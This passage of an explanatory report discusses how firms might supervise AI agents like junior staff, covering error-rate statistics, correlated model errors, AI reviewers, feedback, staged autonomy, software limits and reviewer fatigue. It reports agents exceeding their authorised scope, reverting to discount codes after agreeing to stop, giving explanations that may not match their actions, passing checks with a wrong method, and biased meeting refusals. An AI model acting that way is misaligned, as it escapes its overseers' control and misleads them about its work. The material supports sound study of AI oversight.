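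Small error rates add up quickly over 20 requests. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete all 20 correctly only 36% of the time. The agents finished 39% of series without a mistake, and the 51% figure also includes series in which they made mistakes but had fixed them by the end. Nobody gave the same series to human programmers, so the study can't show whether juniors would do better. Its results show, however, that a score on single tasks can be a poor guide to performance over a week of connected work.

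Published scores can still help a firm choose which agents to try on its own past assignments, one type of task at a time.

### Probation and the rule of three

Suppose a firm checks n pieces of an agent's work and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the firm can rule out any error rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The cutoff is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

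| Checks with no errors | Highest error rate still plausible | Errors this would mean in 10,000 pieces of work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |

If 250 checks, one for each patient in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. One error among the 250 would raise that limit to about 1.9%.

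The rule holds only if the reviewer catches every error. If she catches only a share c of them, the limit rises to 3/(c × n). The managers who reviewed documents labelled as the work of an AI tool caught 41% of the planted errors. At that rate, the limit on the error rate after 250 apparently clean checks would be 2.9%.

A new associate on probation might finish 40 pieces of work in three months, all of them sound, which is still consistent with an error rate of about 7%. Managers accept this uncertainty because they also learn about the associate in other ways, such as whether she asks when an instruction is unclear. With an agent, they have to rely more on the number of pieces checked. The agent can produce 250 pieces quickly, but if each review took 109 minutes, as in GDPval, checking them all would take one person about eleven weeks.

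### When a clean record stops counting

The 3/n rule applies only if future work resembles the work the firm checked. Suppose 240 of the 250 checks were on payment corrections and ten were on refunds. The overall record suggests an error rate of at most 1.2%, but ten clean checks can't rule out an error rate of 26% on refunds (3/n gives 30%, which is slightly too high for so few checks). The checks also have to be independent. If an agent reads each supplier's invoice layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time, checking 250 invoices from five suppliers provides little more information than five checks.

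When a new version of the model is introduced, the system's past work no longer reliably predicts its future work, even if the tasks stay the same. The new version may be better on average and still fail at something the old one did well. For probation, it is closer to a new hire than to an employee with another year's experience.

An AI system's performance can also depend on how its instructions are worded. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents. The scientists asked whether an agent could succeed with different wordings of a task and, separately, whether it could succeed repeatedly with the same wording. In one small trial, an agent did slightly worse with a sparse prompt than with a detailed one. An agent that has done well with one manager's careful instructions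 may therefore do worse for a colleague who writes two lines.

Few firms could manage hundreds of new checks after every change. A more practical first step is to keep a set of past tasks with known answers, including those the agent once got wrong, and rerun it whenever the model, instructions, tools or data sources change. Jarmak similarly recommends requiring a coding agent to pass repeated trials before release.

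The fixed set shows whether a change has broken something, but it can't establish the new error rate, particularly if people have adjusted the instructions until the agent passed. To establish that rate, the firm has to check fresh work, and it should keep the agent under full review until it has checked enough. A firm that can tolerate a 1% error rate needs 300 checks without an error, while one that can tolerate 10% needs only 30. The firm's contract should also let it keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

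### Spot checks when every worker is the same model

Suppose each of 20 associates has a 5% chance of misreading a new type of clause. On average one of them will, and it is extremely unlikely that they all will. If the firm replaces them with 20 copies of one AI model that all read the clause the same way, there is a 95% chance that no copy misreads it and a 5% chance that all of them do. The average number of errors is the same, but the firm now risks getting every contract that contains the clause wrong.

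Real copies are less uniform than this, since an agent that repeats a task sometimes gets a different result. But they are similar enough to change how a supervisor should choose her sample. A manager of 20 associates might check some work from each of them, but with 20 copies she should check some from each type of document and client, especially the unusual ones. If she finds an error, she should search the work of every copy for the same one. Because the copies are similar, one diagnosis can lead to a correction for all of them.

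Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

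The study shows that a firm that uses models from two suppliers doesn't get two independent opinions. It doesn't show that two models are worse than two people at checking each other, because people also find some wrong answers tempting, and the study doesn't compare the overlap in the models' errors with the overlap among human experts.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much information a panel of AI judges provides. Each judge had to choose the better of two answers. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

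n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4.

If two reviewers each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.56, six in a hundred will.

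Panels that mixed leading models with weaker ones had less overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the same questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions. Because a more independent reviewer may also be less accurate, a firm would have to try both approaches on its own work.

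### AI systems as reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta also had each of the ten models review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong. On average, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Seven accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The other three were stricter but rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even language models and a different type of AI judge made some of the same errors.

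AI reviews may be more useful when they reject work than when they approve it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), 216 of 232 rejections came with a demonstration, such as an input and the output it produced. A person can repeat the demonstration and decide whether the result is wrong, but an approval usually gives her nothing comparable to check.

There is some evidence that a second reviewer should be a different model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other company's model, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. The study is small, and Song excluded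 one set of results because its origin was uncertain.

A reviewer with permission to change the work can also make it worse. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes a model that replaced a correct part of its own draft with a version that failed. Letting models review their own code had opposite results for Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Firms can use AI reviewers to point people to possible errors, but these results are a poor basis for letting AI reviewers release work.

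### Questioning the author

A manager who asks a junior where a number came from can learn a lot, because the junior remembers doing the work and takes a risk by lying about it. An AI agent answers by generating new text, which may not match what it did. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

One laboratory had an agent analyse how fast fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. The scientists expected it to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. Instead, the agent used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be typical, so the result was close enough to pass the test. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the problem only by reading how the agent had done the work, since the result alone would have given a supervisor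 no reason to question it.

Reading everything is rarely practical. In another example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totaling more than 7,000 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A supervisor needs a few quick checks that would expose a wrong method. For example, a fly's left and right legs alternate when it walks, so the scientists could plot both and see at a glance whether the agent was reading the right data. A banker could check that a company's balance sheet balances in every year of a forecast.

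Such checks miss some errors too. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, yet the plot of the legs would still look normal.

Some questions are still useful because the supervisor can check the answers. Asking whether the agent is sure gets her only more text, but if she asks which file a figure came from, she can open that file and look.

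### Feedback: repairing the work and keeping the lesson

Feedback on a draft is meant to improve the draft and teach its author. The first purpose carries over reasonably well to AI systems. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents left alone repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests during the next request, depending on the model. When told only that verification had failed, they repaired 28% to 60%. Sending this message after every failed request raised the share of completed series from 51% to 59%.

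Specific feedback worked better than rejecting the code without explanation. With two of the models, naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of unexplained rejection. Asking for a repair when the code was already correct did little harm, since the code still worked after about 98% of those rounds. But repairs to faulty code sometimes broke other parts of the program, so a supervisor needs to check more than the part she complained about.

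The second purpose is harder to achieve, because correcting an agent doesn't normally change the model. The next task starts from the same model as before, and the lesson survives only if the software presents it again. A deployer has several ways to do this:

| Method | What it can do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written corrections | Show the agent a wrong answer beside the right one | The agent copies the example but misses the principle |
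| Stored notes | Supply facts about a client or project when they are relevant | The note is out of date, or the software doesn't retrieve it |
| Changed instructions | Apply a rule to every task and every copy | The rule conflicts with another one, or the agent doesn't follow it |

Anthropic's AI shopkeeper agreed to stop offering discount codes but was offering them again within days. Jarmak recommends keeping the original records behind an agent's notes, so that people can rebuild the notes if a summary left something out.

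New instructions have a great advantage over teaching people because they reach every copy of the AI system at once, but they take time to write and test. If a new rule takes two hours and prevents five minutes of repair on one task in ten, it will have saved as much time as it took after 240 tasks. Changing the instructions also means that some of the agent's clean record no longer counts.

Supervisors can learn some things only by reviewing many decisions together. In the example from Baum and colleagues, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence and gives a plausible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of the refusals go to students who need supervision. The leader can add a rule that gives students priority, after testing it on simulated requests. A human assistant who understood why students mattered might also treat a student's late request for a reference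 differently, but an agent might apply the new rule only to meetings.

Developers can also use feedback to train the model itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that if developers treat every approval as a sign of good work, tired reviewers may train agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't demonstrate it in a deployed agent.

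### Discipline

Firms discipline juniors to make them more careful and to remove those who can't do the job. A firm can also remove an AI agent, though this may mean withdrawing every copy at once. Since the threat of removal doesn't make an agent careful, discipline has to apply to the people who choose, configure and supervise it.

Holding supervisors responsible for an AI system's work is fair only if they have some control over the outcome. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can stop an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or challenge a result. They argue that a supervisor without these powers becomes a "moral crumple zone", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for failures that others helped cause. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work, and that firms should drop targets that reward reviewers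 for volume.

### Growing discretion

Giving a worker more freedom as evidence of reliability accumulates carries over to AI systems better than most supervisory practices do. GitLab, which sells software development tools, advises firms in its guide *Working with agents* to expand an agent's autonomy only as far as they can verify its work. Jarmak proposes expanding autonomy for one class of action at a time and always requiring approval for some actions. An agent that edited documents well would not gain permission to send them as a result.

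Hospitals do much the same with residents, entrusting them with one activity at a time. Offices often give juniors more freedom less formally. An associate who has handled three small deals well may get a larger one, and her manager counts on her to notice when it differs from the others. Supervisors should not expand an agent's permissions on that basis.

An AI system needs more intermediate checks on a long assignment than an experienced junior would. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, a request was about twice as likely to fail if an earlier mistake was still in the code. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 96.5% of requests when nothing earlier was broken, but 78.1% when three or more earlier requests were still failing. Part of the gap arose because the requests that followed a mistake were harder, but the agents also did better on the same requests when they started from correct code. Once an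 agent had repaired its mistake, the next request failed no more often than usual.

A banker should therefore check the historical accounts before the agent builds a forecast on them, and check the forecast before the agent values the company. If she waits for the finished valuation, she may have to redo all three.

### Controls with no close human parallel

A firm can give an AI agent access to one folder for one task and withdraw it afterwards. Changing an employee's access that often would be impractical. Agents have exceeded their authorised scope in tests, so enforcing a limit in software is safer than just writing it in the agent's instructions.

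Software can also make many actions reversible. An agent can work on a copy of a database, and the email system can hold the agent's messages for an hour before sending them. Jarmak recommends keeping backups where the agent can't reach them, since an agent that can delete both the data and the backup can make the loss permanent. Payments and disclosures of confidential information often can't be undone, so a person should approve them first.

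Complete logs are easier to keep for agents than for people, because software can record every command and every file that changed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing the log with the agent's own account to find where they differ. In Jarmak's scheme, work that an agent reports as finished is ready for checking, and it counts as complete only when evidence from outside the agent confirms it.

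When an agent repeats a task, disagreement between the runs is a useful warning that its answer is unstable, but it doesn't reveal mistakes the agent makes every time. Suppose an agent always gives the same wrong answer to 10% of questions and answers another 10% correctly half the time. If each question has two possible answers, three runs will disagree on three quarters of the second group but on none of the first.

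Automatic stops don't require the agent to detect a problem. A deployer can limit spending, time or the number of records an agent changes. Baum and colleagues also suggest handing over to a person when a case is unfamiliar, the stakes are high or the pattern of decisions starts to drift. Jarmak warns that some approval steps only record an objection without stopping the action. A firm can test for this by rejecting a harmless action and checking whether it still happens.

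### Should firms manage agents like junior staff?

Ferrazzi and Smith say an agent can be a teammate, and BNY gives its digital employees managers and something like performance reviews. Treating an agent like a junior employee is useful because managers already know how to assign work, name a responsible person and extend trust gradually. Most of these practices still apply to agents in some form, and a firm that treated its agents as ordinary software might not adopt any of them.

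Three works from the summer and autumn of 2026 show what the analogy with a human junior leaves out. Passi and Singh argue that a person "in the loop" can prevent harm only if she understands what the agent can do, sees what it is doing, has control over it and can step in before it is too late. In their view, companies tend to build pause buttons and approval prompts but do much less to help users understand what they are approving. They want developers and deployers to share the work of oversight that now falls mostly on users.

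One recommendation to developers is to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. In a small Microsoft study that linked each requirement to the agent's record, people worked faster but didn't catch more errors. Users may need training or more time as well as better access to the record.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Their remedies for firms include planting errors for reviewers to catch, giving reviewers breaks, rotating them between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. A reviewer who missed a planted error might take a break or go back for training.

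They reply to three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The second is that better tools would help. They accept this, but point out that a tired reviewer may not use the tools properly. The third is that better-trained AI will make oversight unnecessary, and they reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet.

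The claim about lost skills is plausible but stronger than the evidence for it. Mitchell and colleagues rely on users' own reports, research on earlier kinds of automation and early findings about people who write essays with AI. None of this evidence tracks supervisors of agents over months or years. At the software company that doubled its output, reviews became less thorough when each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle, but the heavier load could have caused this without any loss of skill. Firms need to give each reviewer less work if overload is the main cause, or give reviewers practice if the main cause is lost skill.

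Baum and colleagues put more weight on the rules and values that a supervisor sets before the agent starts. They agree that nobody can foresee every case, so supervisors would keep revising the rules and would still review the work. They think a firm should not deploy a high-risk agent until it can get the agent to follow such rules.

The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. All three works still rely on people to review what agents produce, and sensible advocates of the junior analogy don't claim that review is enough. The sides differ mainly on where a firm should direct additional effort. Passi is an author of two of the works, so those two aren't fully independent evidence.

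For routine work in large volumes, an extra hour is better spent restricting an AI agent's access than reviewing its work, because the restrictions protect every later task and not just the work that a reviewer reads. For a few important and unusual assignments, close review by an expert is probably worth more, because nobody could write good rules for them in advance.

### Which recommendations have been tested

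| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check each stage before the agent builds on it | Tested on code by Cuadron and Gupta, with 59% of series completed instead of 51% |
| Say exactly what is wrong | Tested on two models in the same study |
| Use a different model as the second reviewer | One small study by Song, with mixed results |
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions |
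| Link results to the agent's steps | A small test found faster checking but no more errors caught |
| Extend autonomy in stages | Utah's pilot is doing this, without a comparison group |
| Use rotation, breaks and practice without AI | Mitchell and colleagues call for tests with supervisors of agents |
| Specify rules and values in advance | A philosophical argument from Baum and colleagues, with no test |

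Even the best-supported recommendation may work less well in an office. Cuadron and Gupta's outside check was a set of hidden tests that applied the same standard every time. A lawyer or banker who checks each stage will miss some errors and sometimes object to correct work. An experiment could compare one review at the end of an assignment with several shorter ones along the way, keeping the reviewer's total time the same.

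### Training future supervisors

All these practices need people who can recognise bad work. GitLab points out that agents are now getting much the same coding tasks that teams have used to turn engineers into seniors. It advises firms to keep developing their engineers, but says it will work out this part of its guide later. In banking, Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, says companies must find new ways to combine apprenticeships with the use of AI (Crosman, 2026, *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*). Neither source provides evidence that a particular programme works.

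A bank could start by having new analysts write some credit memos without AI and compare them with an agent's drafts. The analysts could then review drafts with planted errors, and a senior banker could explain any errors they missed. This training costs money, and in the apprenticeship model, a firm has less reason to pay for it as the AI gets better at the work trainees used to do.

In the credit memo example, the agent was worth using only if the reviewer missed fewer than about 7% of its bad drafts. By the rule of three, an analyst would have to catch all 43 of 43 bad drafts before the bank could be 95% confident that she met this standard. To find out whether practice without AI helps, the bank could assign it to a random half of its new analysts and compare how many errors the two groups catch a year later.
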